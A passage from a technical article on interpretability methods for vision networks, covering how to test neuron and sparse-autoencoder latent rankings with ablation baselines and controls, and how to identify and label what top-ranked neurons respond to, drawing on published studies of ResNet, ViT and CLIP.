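Removing almost any neurons does some damage, so a fall in the output means little without a comparison. The simplest comparison is with many random sets of the same size. The five-neuron layer has only ten possible pairs, so we can test them all. Zeroing the top two neurons by contribution leaves the lowest logit of the ten (0.81), while zeroing the top two by min-max score leaves the highest (8.25). A real layer has too many sets to try, but a thousand random ones are enough to show whether removing the ranked set has an unusually large effect.

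The result depends on which neurons the random sets can include. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) tested rankings of 30,000 sparse autoencoder latents, of which at most 64 are active on any one image. Ten latents drawn at random from all 30,000 would all be inactive about 98% of the time, so removing them would usually change nothing, and almost any ranking would look good by comparison. Dreyer and colleagues therefore drew their random order only from the active latents.

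A stricter control is to choose random neurons whose activations are about as large as those of the ranked ones. In the example, the closest match for B and D is A and C, whose activations add up to 12, compared with 10 for B and D. Zeroing A and C leaves a logit of 7.86, while zeroing B and D leaves 0.81. The size of the activations can't explain why removing B and D lowers the logit so much more.

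One weakness of matching on raw activation is that each neuron's scale is arbitrary in a ReLU network. Multiplying the change in a neuron's activation by the overall size of its outgoing weights gives a better measure, because the product reflects how far the removal moves the next layer's inputs.

### Choosing the baseline value

Zero ablation sets a removed neuron's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a reference set. Resampling uses the neuron's activation for another random input. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, add peak ablation, which uses the neuron's most common value. They sort its activations over a dataset into narrow bins and take the midpoint of the fullest bin.

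Neuron A drops from third place to last in the contribution scores when the baseline is its mean instead of zero. Changing the baseline also changes where the deletion curve ends. Setting every neuron to zero gives a logit of 0, while setting every neuron to its mean gives 1.23, the logit for an average image.

The other options differ from the mean when later layers are not linear. Suppose a neuron's activation *y* is 0 for 90% of the reference images and 5 for the rest, and a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(*y* − 1). The mean is 0.5, a value the first neuron never takes. Both the mean and the peak value, 0, leave the second neuron at 0. Resampling usually gives 0 but sometimes 5, so the second neuron's average is 0.4. When researchers resample several neurons, taking all the values from one image keeps the combination realistic, but using a different image for each neuron may not.

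The reference set for the mean also matters. D's mean over all the reference images is 0.4, but its mean over photographs of dogs might be 5. Setting D to 5 would lower the logit by only 0.7, because the replacement value would still indicate a dog. This baseline is suitable for explaining why the photograph differs from other photographs of dogs, but not why the network recognised a dog at all.

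Pochinkov and colleagues argue that removing a neuron harms a network in two ways. It removes the information the neuron carried about the input, and it adds noise if the replacement value is far from the neuron's usual value. No constant carries information about the input, so any difference in damage between replacing with zero, the mean or the peak should come from the noise.

They tested this on several language models and one vision transformer, ViT-Base. They removed randomly chosen attention neurons, which are elements of the attention layers' output just before its last multiplication by weights. The table shows accuracy after they removed half of the attention neurons. For ViT-Base, accuracy is the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet images classified correctly, and for the language model Mistral 7B, it is the percentage of next words or word fragments predicted correctly.

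| Replacement value | ViT-Base | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 80.3 | 60.1 |
| Peak | 47.7 ± 3.6 | 51.3 ± 0.1 |
| Mean | 48.7 ± 5.4 | 49.7 ± 0.7 |
| Zero | 48.7 ± 2.5 | 48.0 ± 0.5 |
| Resampled from random inputs | 39.3 ± 1.8 | 17.9 to 27.0, depending on the type of input |

In ViT-Base, the three constants did equally well, and the results depended more on which neurons were removed than on which constant replaced them. One likely reason is that attention neurons' activations tend to be centred on zero, as Pochinkov and colleagues found in the language model RoBERTa, so the three constants are nearly equal. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so their mean is above zero and the choice of constant could matter more there.

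Resampling did worse in ViT-Base, but its replacement values came from images of random pixels, so the result is weak evidence about resampling from other photographs. The experiment also measured average accuracy after random removals, and that average can stay the same while the ranking for a single image changes.

### When the baseline changes which method wins

The effect of the baseline on comparisons between methods is better documented for heatmaps. Researchers test these with the same deletion and insertion procedures, replacing pixels instead of activations. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 heatmap methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50 and 11 baselines, including zero, the mean, random noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. In the deletion test, the order of the methods changed greatly with the baseline.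 Results for a vision transformer were similarly unstable.

Picard and colleagues show that this can happen even in a linear model. When the baseline is zero, their derivation favours methods that account for the size of the input, such as gradient times input. When the baseline adds random noise to the existing value, it favours methods based on the gradient alone.

In the five-neuron layer too, the ranking a test favours depends on how the test changes the activations, even with the same network and image. Setting a neuron to zero changes the logit by its weight times its activation, so the order from largest effect to smallest is D, B, A, C, E. Shifting each activation by the same amount changes the logit in proportion to that neuron's weight, which gives B, D, E, C, A. The first test would favour gradient times activation, and the second would favour internal influence.

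The insertion test gave a much more stable order, but Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading. They measured how unusual each altered image was by comparing the network's internal response to it with its responses to training images. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, because the test begins with an image made entirely of baseline values. Most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal.

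They also found that the baselines which removed the most information pushed images furthest from the training data. To improve this trade-off, they generated a baseline image that brings the network's last hidden layer close to zero. This method treats zero activation as the absence of information, which would be wrong for a neuron like A that is almost always on.

Picard and colleagues ran a simpler check, replacing the whole image with the baseline. Many existing baselines failed because the network still predicted a class with confidence. The same check works for neurons if we set the whole layer to its baseline values and see whether the output favours any class.

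### States the network never meets

Removing neurons can put a network in a state that no image would produce. The later layers were not trained on such states, so the output may change partly because the state is unusual, and not only because information was lost.

Suppose neuron A feeds a later neuron that computes ReLU(7 − *a*), where *a* is A's activation. Since *a* is at least 7.5 for every image in the reference set, the later neuron always outputs 0 on these images. Setting A to zero raises the later neuron's activation to 7. If that neuron's weight to the "dog" logit is −1, the logit falls by 7. This is more than the 4.2 that D contributes, so A would seem to be the most important neuron for every image. Setting A to its mean of 8.8 keeps the later neuron's output at 0.

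Setting a removed neuron to its mean can still produce activations that no image could cause when neurons normally vary together. Suppose *p* and *q* are equal for every image, so a later neuron that computes ReLU(*q* − *p*) always outputs 0. If both are 6 for this image and both have a mean of 1, setting only *p* to its mean raises the later neuron's activation to 5. The risk grows as more neurons are removed, so the early part of a deletion curve is usually the most trustworthy.

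Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, estimated how much of the drop in accuracy in a pixel test comes from such artefacts. They blurred parts of ImageNet photographs and measured ResNet-50's accuracy. One run blurred the pixels that a heatmap method ranked highest, and another blurred those it ranked lowest. They then repeated both runs using heatmaps from other, randomly chosen photographs.

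A heatmap from another photograph contains little information about which pixels matter in this one. If blurring its highest-ranked pixels does more damage than blurring its lowest-ranked ones, the difference should come from artefacts, such as the shapes of the blurred areas. Brocki and Chung used this to derive an upper limit on the artefacts:

limit = *U* + *F′* − *U′*,

where *F* is the loss of accuracy, added up along the curve, when the highest-ranked pixels go first, and *U* is the loss when the lowest-ranked pixels go first. *F′* and *U′* are the same quantities with the borrowed heatmaps. The part of *F* due to lost information must lie between *F* minus the limit and *F*. The table shows the results for up to 20% of the pixels, multiplied by 100.

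| Method | Total loss (*F*) | Upper limit on artefacts | Loss due to information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 6.0 | 0.2 | 5.8 to 6.0 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 5.7 | 0.2 | 5.5 to 5.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| Plain gradient | 3.8 | 0.4 | 3.4 to 3.8 |
| Random order | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 to 2.1 |

The ranges don't overlap, so artefacts can't explain the order of the methods. This is compatible with the instability Picard and colleagues found, because Brocki and Chung used only one baseline, blurring. Artefacts can be small enough to allow a fair comparison under one baseline even if another baseline would order the methods differently.

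Their estimate assumes that heatmaps borrowed from other images are uninformative. This assumption does not carry over to neurons, because a neuron that detects fur does so in every photograph, whereas a pixel in the corner has no fixed meaning. Borrowed rankings are still a useful control. If removing the top neurons for a photograph of a teapot lowers the "dog" logit as much as removing the top neurons for the dog photograph, the ranking is not specific to the dog photograph.

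### Six scores compared on CLIP

Dreyer and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on latents in CLIP, the network that matches images with text. They used vision transformer versions, which compute the image vector from the class token after the last block. The output was the cosine similarity between this vector and the vector for a class name, which measures how closely the two vectors align.

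Their sparse autoencoder rebuilds the class token as a sum of latents, each with an activation for the image and a fixed vector of length 1. The main tests compared six ways of ordering the latents:

- **Activation times gradient**, which estimates the effect of setting the latent to zero.
- **Logit Lens**, which is the similarity between the latent's own vector and the class name's vector, and is the same for every image.
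- **Activation times Logit Lens.**
- **Energy**, which is the activation times the length of the latent's vector. Since every vector has length 1, this is just the raw activation.
- **Integrated gradients**, which averages gradients over 10 steps.
- **A random order** of the active latents.

If a certain bias in the network is small, the first score is approximately proportional to

activation × (similarity to the class name − *y* × similarity to the image vector),

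where *y* is the current output. The proportionality also involves a factor for the size of the latent's vector. The subtraction is needed because cosine similarity depends only on direction. Suppose *y* is 0.25, and a latent's vector has a similarity of 0.20 to the class name and 0.90 to the image vector. Logit Lens gives it a positive score of 0.20, but the term in brackets is 0.20 − 0.25 × 0.90 = −0.025. Removing a little of this latent would turn the image vector slightly towards the class name and raise the output.

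The tests used 50 ImageNet images from each of 100 classes. In local deletion, Dreyer and colleagues ranked the latents separately for each image and set the top ten to zero, one after another. In global deletion, they averaged each latent's score over the 50 images of a class and removed the same latents from all 50. In insertion, they set all the latents to zero, then restored them starting with the highest-ranked. Only the local tests evaluate rankings for a single image.

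Dreyer and colleagues report that activation times gradient produced the largest fall in deletion and the fastest recovery in insertion. On CLIP with ViT-L/14, integrated gradients had areas of 16.9 and 17.7 in the two deletion tests, where lower is better, compared with 25.3 and 25.7 for a random order. Logit Lens scored 20.0 in both tests, and raw activation scored between 19.2 and 21.5. In insertion, where higher is better, integrated gradients scored 23.1 and a random order 10.0. The standard errors were about 0.01, so chance does not plausibly explain these differences.

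Averaged over the two deletion tests, ranking latents by raw activation improved on a random order by more than half as much as integrated gradients did. By contrast, raw activation gave weak results for ordinary neurons, such as the correlation of 0.07 in the conductance experiments. One likely reason for the difference is that the latents' vectors all have the same length, which gives their activations a common scale that ordinary neurons lack.

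The common scale also makes ranking by raw activation a useful control. Removing the ten most active latents eliminates the largest total activation possible for ten latents. Ranking by activation times gradient still did better, so its advantage can't come from removing larger activations.

When latents were ranked by raw activation, removing or restoring the first one often had an unexpected effect on the output of the two largest models. Dreyer and colleagues infer that some highly active latents contribute nothing to the output or even counteract it.

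The ranking of the other scores depended on the test. Activation times Logit Lens did about as well as the gradient scores in deletion but often worse in insertion. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that interactions between latents matter more in the first steps of insertion. Integrated gradients tended to do best once many latents had been removed, but with 10 steps it takes about ten times as much computation as activation times gradient.

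In a further deletion test, Dreyer and colleagues averaged the scores over 500 random reference images instead of images of the class. All the scores that depend on the reference images then did much worse, and Logit Lens did best. A latent that matters to one class can have an average score close to zero when the images come from many classes.

The study's conditions favoured activation times gradient. The score estimates the effect of setting a latent to zero, which is what the tests did. Zero is also a natural baseline here because each latent is inactive on the vast majority of images, unlike neuron A. Only a normalisation step and fixed weights separate the class token from the image vector, so the gradient estimate has few sources of error. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that working only on the last block may overlook what happens in earlier layers.

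### What the scores revealed about CLIP

Dreyer and colleagues then looked for errors by applying the z-score to contributions instead of activations. For each class, they measured the mean and standard deviation of every latent's contribution over about 200 training images. Next, they searched for images of other things that CLIP still matched strongly with the class name. If a latent's contribution to such a match was more than three standard deviations above its mean for the class, they inspected the latent by hand.

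This uncovered more than 220 failures of four kinds. Some came from words with several meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine. Others came from compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", writing in the image, and features that often appear alongside the class. Classifiers trained directly on CLIP's image vectors handled ambiguous words and writing better, but were more prone to errors from accompanying features.

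A ranking can also be tested by changing the images instead of removing latents. Dreyer and colleagues trained a classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, using image vectors from a version of CLIP for skin lesions. Two of the latents that contributed most to "not melanoma", with average shares of 4.9% and 2.8%, responded to red or pink colouring in the background. If the classifier relied on this colour, making the images redder should produce more "not melanoma" answers.

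Adding red lowered accuracy on melanoma images from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on the other images from 68.1% to 82.8%. The researchers then trained a new classifier after adding random variation along the direction of the red latent, so that redness became an unreliable clue. With this classifier, adding red reduced accuracy on melanoma images by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6.

This is stronger evidence than a deletion curve alone, because the network computes all its activations from an actual image. It confirms that the classifier relied on redness, but not the exact shares of 4.9% and 2.8%. Adding red may also alter other latents, and heavily reddened images could be unusual.

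### Are selective neurons more important?

Researchers first removed neurons to find out whether some kinds matter more than others, and only later to test rankings for one image. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) studied selective neurons, such as "cat neurons" that respond only to pictures of cats. These are the easiest to interpret, and many earlier studies had focused on them. Morcos and Barrett deleted neurons singly and in groups, and measured how much worse the network became at classifying images. They found little relationship between a neuron's selectivity and its importance.

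*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* later found that selectivity does predict importance for particular classes. Both findings can be true. Suppose a network recognises 1,000 equally common classes, and deleting its cat neuron reduces accuracy on cats from 80% to 0%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.08 percentage points. If deleting an unselective neuron reduces accuracy by one percentage point on each of 500 classes, overall accuracy falls by 0.5 points. Judged by overall accuracy, the second neuron appears about six times as important, although the network can't recognise cats without the first.

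Neither result shows how important a neuron is to a single image. A selective neuron that responds to the image can be a reasonable candidate for the top of a ranking, but only a test on that image can confirm its rank.

Morcos and Barrett also found that networks that classify new images well withstand deletions better than networks that only memorised their training images. Deleting neurons one at a time from a network that generalises well may therefore produce small, nearly equal effects, particularly if other neurons can take over the deleted neuron's role. A deletion curve is more informative for such a network because it shows the effect of removing neurons together.

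### Range-normalised activation

None of these experiments removes neurons in order of their range-normalised activation for one image. The Energy score in the CLIP study is raw activation, and selectivity compares average responses to different classes. The closest evidence comes from Kwon and colleagues, who found that the logit dropped sharply when they removed their circuits. Each circuit starts from a neuron with a high relative activation but also includes neurons chosen for other reasons, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of relative activation.

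A direct test would rank the same layer by min-max score, z-score, raw activation and gradient times activation, then compare the deletion and insertion curves over many images. It would need random sets matched for the size of the change, and more than one baseline value. Mean ablation would be especially informative for the z-score. In a last hidden layer, setting a neuron to its mean changes the logit by exactly

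weight × standard deviation × z-score.

A ranking by z-score uses only the last of these three factors, so it can predict the effect of removal only if the product of weight and standard deviation is similar across neurons. In the five-neuron example, E has the highest z-score, 9.5, but its standard deviation of 0.02 and weight of 0.3 reduce its effect to 0.06. D has a lower z-score, 4.7, but its standard deviation of 1.2 and weight of 0.7 give it an effect of 3.92.

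## Identifying what the top-ranked neurons respond to

In the five-neuron example, each neuron came with a description such as "fur" or "dog face". In a real network, a ranking gives only numbers, such as "channel 136", and someone has to find out what each of the top channels responds to. This involves three steps:

1. Find the part of the image that produces the neuron's activation.
2. Find out what the neuron responds to in other images. The usual evidence is the dataset images that activate it most, images that software synthesises to activate it, or a text label from an automated method.
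3. Check that the description fits this image. The feature should appear in the part found in step 1, other images with a similar activation should also contain it, and covering it should lower the activation.

The third step is easy to skip because the label "dog face" seems an obvious match for a photograph containing a dog, even if the neuron was responding to the collar. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) warn of a similar confirmation bias: people interpreting series of synthesised images more readily notice changes in an attribute they already expect.

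### Where the response comes from

The quickest way to identify what a channel responds to is to enlarge its feature map to the size of the image and overlay it on the image. The peak marks only where on the feature map's grid the channel responded, and the pixels that caused the response may lie elsewhere.

One reason is that each value in a feature map depends on a much larger region than the square it covers in the overlay. Researchers also call this region the receptive field, in a narrower sense than the one used earlier. With 3-by-3 filters, a value in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels and a value in the second on 5 by 5. The region grows faster as the network shrinks the grid. Once neighbouring values are 16 pixels apart, each further layer adds 32 pixels to the region's width. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, a value covers a 16-by-16 square in the overlay but depends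 on 196 by 196 pixels, which is most of a 224-by-224 image.

A filter can also shift the response. If its only positive weights are in its left-hand column, it responds most when the feature is one position to the left of its centre, so its response peaks one position to the right of the feature. Shifts from several layers can add up.

In a transformer, attention can carry information from one patch's token to another's. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes sparse autoencoder latents that respond to specific rows, columns or patches of the image in early layers. In deeper layers, the responses of such position-sensitive latents spread out, probably because attention mixes the positional information. A peak at one patch in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the patch itself contains the feature.

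Occlusion tests the pixels directly by covering one square of the image, measuring the neuron's activation again and repeating this at other positions. The square that lowers the activation most hides something the neuron depends on. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski et al., 2021) used squares of 90 by 90 pixels, each filled with the average colour of the pixels it covered. A square of that size hides about 16% of a 224-by-224 image, so it may not separate an eye from the face around it. Smaller squares locate features more precisely but can miss redundant ones, since covering one of two eyes might not change the activation.

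### Eight neurons on one image

A backward pass can also trace a neuron's activation to pixels, for example by starting relevance propagation at the neuron instead of at a logit. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, tried this on eight active neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, using one photograph that the network classified as a toyshop. Each neuron in this layer receives every output of the previous layer, so it has no feature map and can depend on the whole image.

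Ordinary relevance propagation produced almost the same heatmap for all eight. Gu and colleagues explain that practically the same earlier neurons receive relevance wherever the backward pass starts, because those neurons were active on the image. The shares of relevance differ slightly, but pixels on prominent edges always get large shares.

Their contrastive method runs the backward pass a second time, after reversing the signs of the weights that feed into the chosen neuron. It then subtracts the second heatmap from the first and sets negative values to zero:

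contrastive relevance = max(0, *R* − *R′*).

Suppose the first pass assigns 60% of the relevance to outlines, 30% to a tiger and 10% to everything else, and the second assigns 60%, 5% and 35%. Subtracting the second from the first and setting negative values to zero leaves 25% for the tiger and zero for the outlines and everything else.

The contrastive heatmaps of the eight neurons were much more distinct. One highlighted a lion, one a gorilla, one a monkey and one a panda. Two highlighted the eyes of an elephant and a bird, and two highlighted the same tiger. To check these locations, Gu and colleagues replaced the 9 by 9 pixels around each heatmap's peak with their average values over the dataset. Replacing a patch often reduced activation most in the neuron whose heatmap peaked there. Other patch sizes and other neurons gave similar results.

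This is good evidence for the locations, since each patch covers only about 0.2% of the image, but the published comparison uses a single photograph. The comparison also doesn't show what the neurons detect. A neuron that depends on a patch of tiger could be responding to stripes, the color orange or the edge of an ear. Gu and colleagues found that many active neurons share the same heatmap, so location alone often isn't enough to distinguish them.

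Achtibat and colleagues obtained distinct heatmaps for different channels without subtraction. One likely reason is that a convolutional channel has activations at many spatial positions, and the backward pass starts from those where the channel responded. Two channels that respond in different places therefore have different starting points.

### Strongest photographs and synthesised images

The simplest way to find what a neuron responds to is to sort the reference set by the neuron's activation and look at the top images. These images can mislead because features occur together in photographs. For example, the top images for a neuron that responds to dogs' eyes will be full of dogs' faces.

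Synthesised images are meant to avoid this. The software starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. In principle, the result contains only what drives the neuron, so it should show an eye without a face. But the method needs extra constraints to produce recognisable pictures, and these also shape what the pictures show.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether such images help people predict what activates a neuron. As neurons, they used channels of InceptionV1, averaged over all positions. For each neuron, they took a photograph that activated it strongly and made two copies, each with a square covered. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the neuron more. Most first saw nine reference images for the neuron,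 while a control group saw none.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%. The experts were two of the researchers.

| Reference images | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised | 67% | 69% |
| Strongest photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred outside the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

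The crowdworkers' figures have margins of three to four percentage points. Reference images helped, but synthesised ones helped no more than ordinary photographs. People also did better than chance with no information about the neuron, perhaps because they assumed that covering the main object matters most.

Participants chose the wrong copy about a third of the time, even though they had reference images and the two squares were the most different ones available. With access to the network, it is therefore better to measure the effect of covering a region than to judge it from the neuron's top images.

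### An automated interpretability score

Human experiments are too expensive to cover whole networks. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automates a related task, in which people see some images that activate a neuron strongly and others that activate it weakly, then decide which of two new images activates it more. The paper's Machine Interpretability Score replaces the person with DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people.

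Let *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating examples, and *q*⁺ and *q*⁻ the new images. The function *s* gives an image's average similarity to a set of examples. The score for one task is

σ(*c* × {[*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)] − [*s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻)]}),

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *c* is a constant fitted to human results. The score is high when the strongly activating image resembles *E*⁺ more than the weakly activating image does. A neuron's final score is the average over 20 tasks.

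The score had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy across 767 neurons. Random variation in the human results limits any such correlation to about 0.82. In each of two networks, the researchers also ran the human experiment on the 42 untested neurons with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. People found the high-scoring neurons easier than randomly chosen ones and the low-scoring neurons harder.

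"Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans" scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 models for interpretability and found that more accurate models tended to have less interpretable neurons. The score could help flag top-ranked neurons that people are unlikely to describe well. But it uses only the images with the most extreme activations, so a high score does not show that a description holds for an image that activates the neuron moderately.

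### When a label fits only the strongest responses

Many methods label a neuron using only the images that activate it most. MILAN, which writes captions for neurons, uses the top 15 images, and *CLIP-Dissect* uses the top 100. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), Oikarinen and Weng tested how much of a neuron's effect on the network comes from such images.

They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and ran the network on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. For each image, they measured the neuron's impact as

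½ × (change in accuracy + reduction in loss).

The first term is positive if the network classifies the image correctly only with the neuron, and negative if it does so only without the neuron. The second term is how much the neuron reduces the loss, which is higher when the network gives the correct class a lower probability. Both terms are fractions of the network's total over all images. Oikarinen and Weng then summed the absolute values of a neuron's impacts on the images that activate it most, and divided this by the sum for all images.

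| Most activating images | Share of all images | Share of impact, all neurons | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% | 12.4% | 39.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 84.6% |

The 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly make up 0.2% of the images and account for 1.5% of its impact. On average, each has more than seven times the impact of a typical image, but most of the neuron's impact comes from the many images that activate it less.

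The zero baseline probably affects these figures, and using the mean instead could shift more of the impact to the strongest responses. Because the figures use absolute values, small changes in either direction also add up over 50,000 images.

For a single image, it matters how close its activation of a neuron is to that neuron's strongest activations. If a layer has 2,048 neurons and each has a list of the 100 images that activate it most, the lists have 204,800 places in total, so each of 50,000 images appears in about four lists on average. An image's ten top-ranked neurons will therefore often include some whose labels come from much stronger responses than the image produces.

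A high min-max score reduces this risk because the activation is near the top of the neuron's range. A neuron can make a high contribution even when its activation is far below its maximum. In the five-neuron example, D contributes most to the "dog" logit, but its activation is 6 and its maximum is 40. The image that produced 40 might not contain a dog.

Oikarinen and Weng divided the activations of neuron 136, in ResNet-50's last stage, into eight equal ranges and recorded which classes appeared in each. The highest ranges contained mostly snow and skiing, while lower ones contained dog-like animals. If this neuron ranked highly for a photo of a dog on a lawn, a label based on the images that activate it most would wrongly suggest that the photo contained snow. Neuron 140 responded to birds throughout its range, but to different types at different activation levels.

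A simple precaution is to look at reference images that activate the neuron about as strongly as the photograph does, as well as those that activate it most. If the two groups show different things, only the first group is relevant to the photograph.

### How well labels predict activations

Oikarinen and Weng's own labels cover the whole range. A linear explanation is a weighted sum of concepts, such as

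predicted activation = 3 × (probability of a dog) + 2 × (probability of snow).

The probabilities come either from the dataset's labels or from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a piece of text. The method chooses up to ten concepts per neuron, adding each one only if it improves the prediction enough.

To compare labelling methods, they used a different SigLIP model to predict activations from the labels on 10,000 images not used to fit the explanations. In ResNet-50's last stage, the correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.38 for their SigLIP-based explanations, 0.19 for *CLIP-Dissect* and 0.09 for MILAN. In ViT-B/16, it was 0.35 for theirs and 0.17 for *CLIP-Dissect*.

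They also replaced each neuron's activation with the predicted value and measured how much the network's loss changed. A perfect prediction would score 1, and always predicting the neuron's mean would score 0. Their explanations scored 0.073 and the earlier methods scored 0.022 or less, so even the best explanations captured little of what the neurons did in the network.

These comparisons favour linear explanations in two ways. First, the SigLIP-based linear explanations average 4.7 concepts per neuron in ResNet-50 and 1.8 in ViT-B/16, while the other methods use one. Second, SigLIP both produces and scores these explanations. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems by limiting every method to one concept and asking people to judge whether that concept was present in each image.

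This kind of study is difficult because most concepts are rare and people make mistakes. The researchers estimated that crowdworkers gave the wrong answer 23% of the time. If a concept appears in 10 of 1,000 images, a worker with that error rate would correctly mark about 8 of them but also wrongly mark about 228 others. Judging all 50,000 images for one neuron and one label would also cost around $600.

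They reduced the cost in two ways. First, they used SigLIP to choose images that were likely to be informative, and corrected the estimate for this selection. Second, they combined the workers' answers using Bayes' rule. Suppose a concept has a 5% chance of being present in an image before anyone looks. If two of three workers mark it, a majority vote would count it as present, but Bayes' rule gives a probability of only about 15%. If all three mark it, the probability rises to about 66%.

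The final study compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons in ResNet-50 and 100 in ViT-B/16. It used 180 images per neuron and label, with three workers per image, and cost $2,160. Linear explanations had the highest correlation in both networks, but it was only about 0.2.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed figures from an earlier version of the study, which used 90 images per neuron and two workers per image. The table shows the average correlations. The columns marked "with SigLIP" use SigLIP's estimate as the starting probability in Bayes' rule, while the others use the same starting probability for every image.

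| Labelling method | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16, with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| *CLIP-Dissect* | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| DnD | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |

Linear explanations came first in every column, but without SigLIP's estimates, their lead in both networks shrank to only slightly more than the statistical uncertainty. Their advantage over *CLIP-Dissect* is therefore less certain than the ranking suggests.

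DnD and MAIA use large language models. DnD summarises captions of the images that activate a neuron most strongly, and MAIA runs its own experiments, such as editing images. Neither consistently outperformed the simpler methods. The researchers suggest that both concentrate on the strongest responses, which makes their labels too specific, and that their labels vary more in quality. The study covers only a few models and mostly later layers, so other methods might do better on earlier layers.

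*LINE* shows that a label can fit a neuron's strongest responses without fitting the rest. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the concept's score is the neuron's average activation on those pictures. Over ten rounds, the language model uses the scores to propose better concepts. For one neuron, this changed the label from "pool table" to "weightlifting".

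On ResNet-50, images generated from *LINE*'s labels activated the neuron more than control images did about 97% of the time, compared with 87% for *CLIP-Dissect*. But the correlation between the neuron's activation and SigLIP's score for how well each image matched the label was only about 0.08 for *LINE* and 0.03 for *CLIP-Dissect*. A label can name something that strongly activates a neuron and still poorly predict how the neuron responds to most photographs. *LINE* also checks labels by editing the concept out of an image and measuring how much the activation falls, which fits the third step better than either score.

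### Neurons that respond to something missing

A neuron can rank highly because a feature is absent from the image. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron must have a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept, and something else must activate it when the concept is missing.

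Suppose a neuron helps to distinguish border collies from Leonbergers, another breed of dog. Its activation is ReLU(*b* − 2*l*), where *b* measures border collie features and *l* measures Leonberger features. On a photograph of a border collie, *b* is 5 and *l* is 0, so the activation is 5. If Leonberger features raised *l* to 2, the activation would fall to 1. Ranking the neuron highly for this photograph can be right, but a heatmap can only highlight the border collie, because no pixels correspond to the missing Leonberger. The images that activate the neuron most strongly don't show a Leonberger either.

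Hesse and colleagues tested how strongly such features suppress neurons in ImageNet models. For each channel or neuron in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The table shows the average activation for different patches.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | The neuron's least activating patch | The neuron's most activating patch |
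|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG-19, the least activating patches reduced the activation by 68%, compared with 10% for random patches, so the effect isn't just from pasting something into the image. The evidence for the transformer is less clear because even the most activating patches lowered the activation slightly.

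The test shows that neurons can be suppressed this way, but not that an absence mattered for a particular photograph. The definition is also broad. Almost any neuron with negative weights will have some pattern that lowers its activation, so the size of the effect matters more than whether a neuron meets the definition.

To find the missing concept, Hesse and colleagues suggest looking for the images or patches that give the neuron its lowest value, measured before the activation function because ReLU would set negative values to zero. They also compute heatmaps for the same neuron on images of other classes. If a Leonberger suppresses the neuron, the Leonberger's pixels should have negative relevance in these heatmaps. In ResNet-50, they found several channels that responded to one class and were suppressed by features of similar classes. Negative relevance can also be noise, so they recommend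 using both methods.

A related experiment shows that overlooking absent features can lead to misclassified images. The researchers trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which all of the benign examples and none of the malignant ones had a coloured patch. A standard remedy penalises the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. But the network could still treat a missing patch as evidence of malignancy, and it correctly classified only 17% of malignant lesions that had a patch. Penalising both kinds of evidence raised this to 43%.

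### Polysemantic neurons

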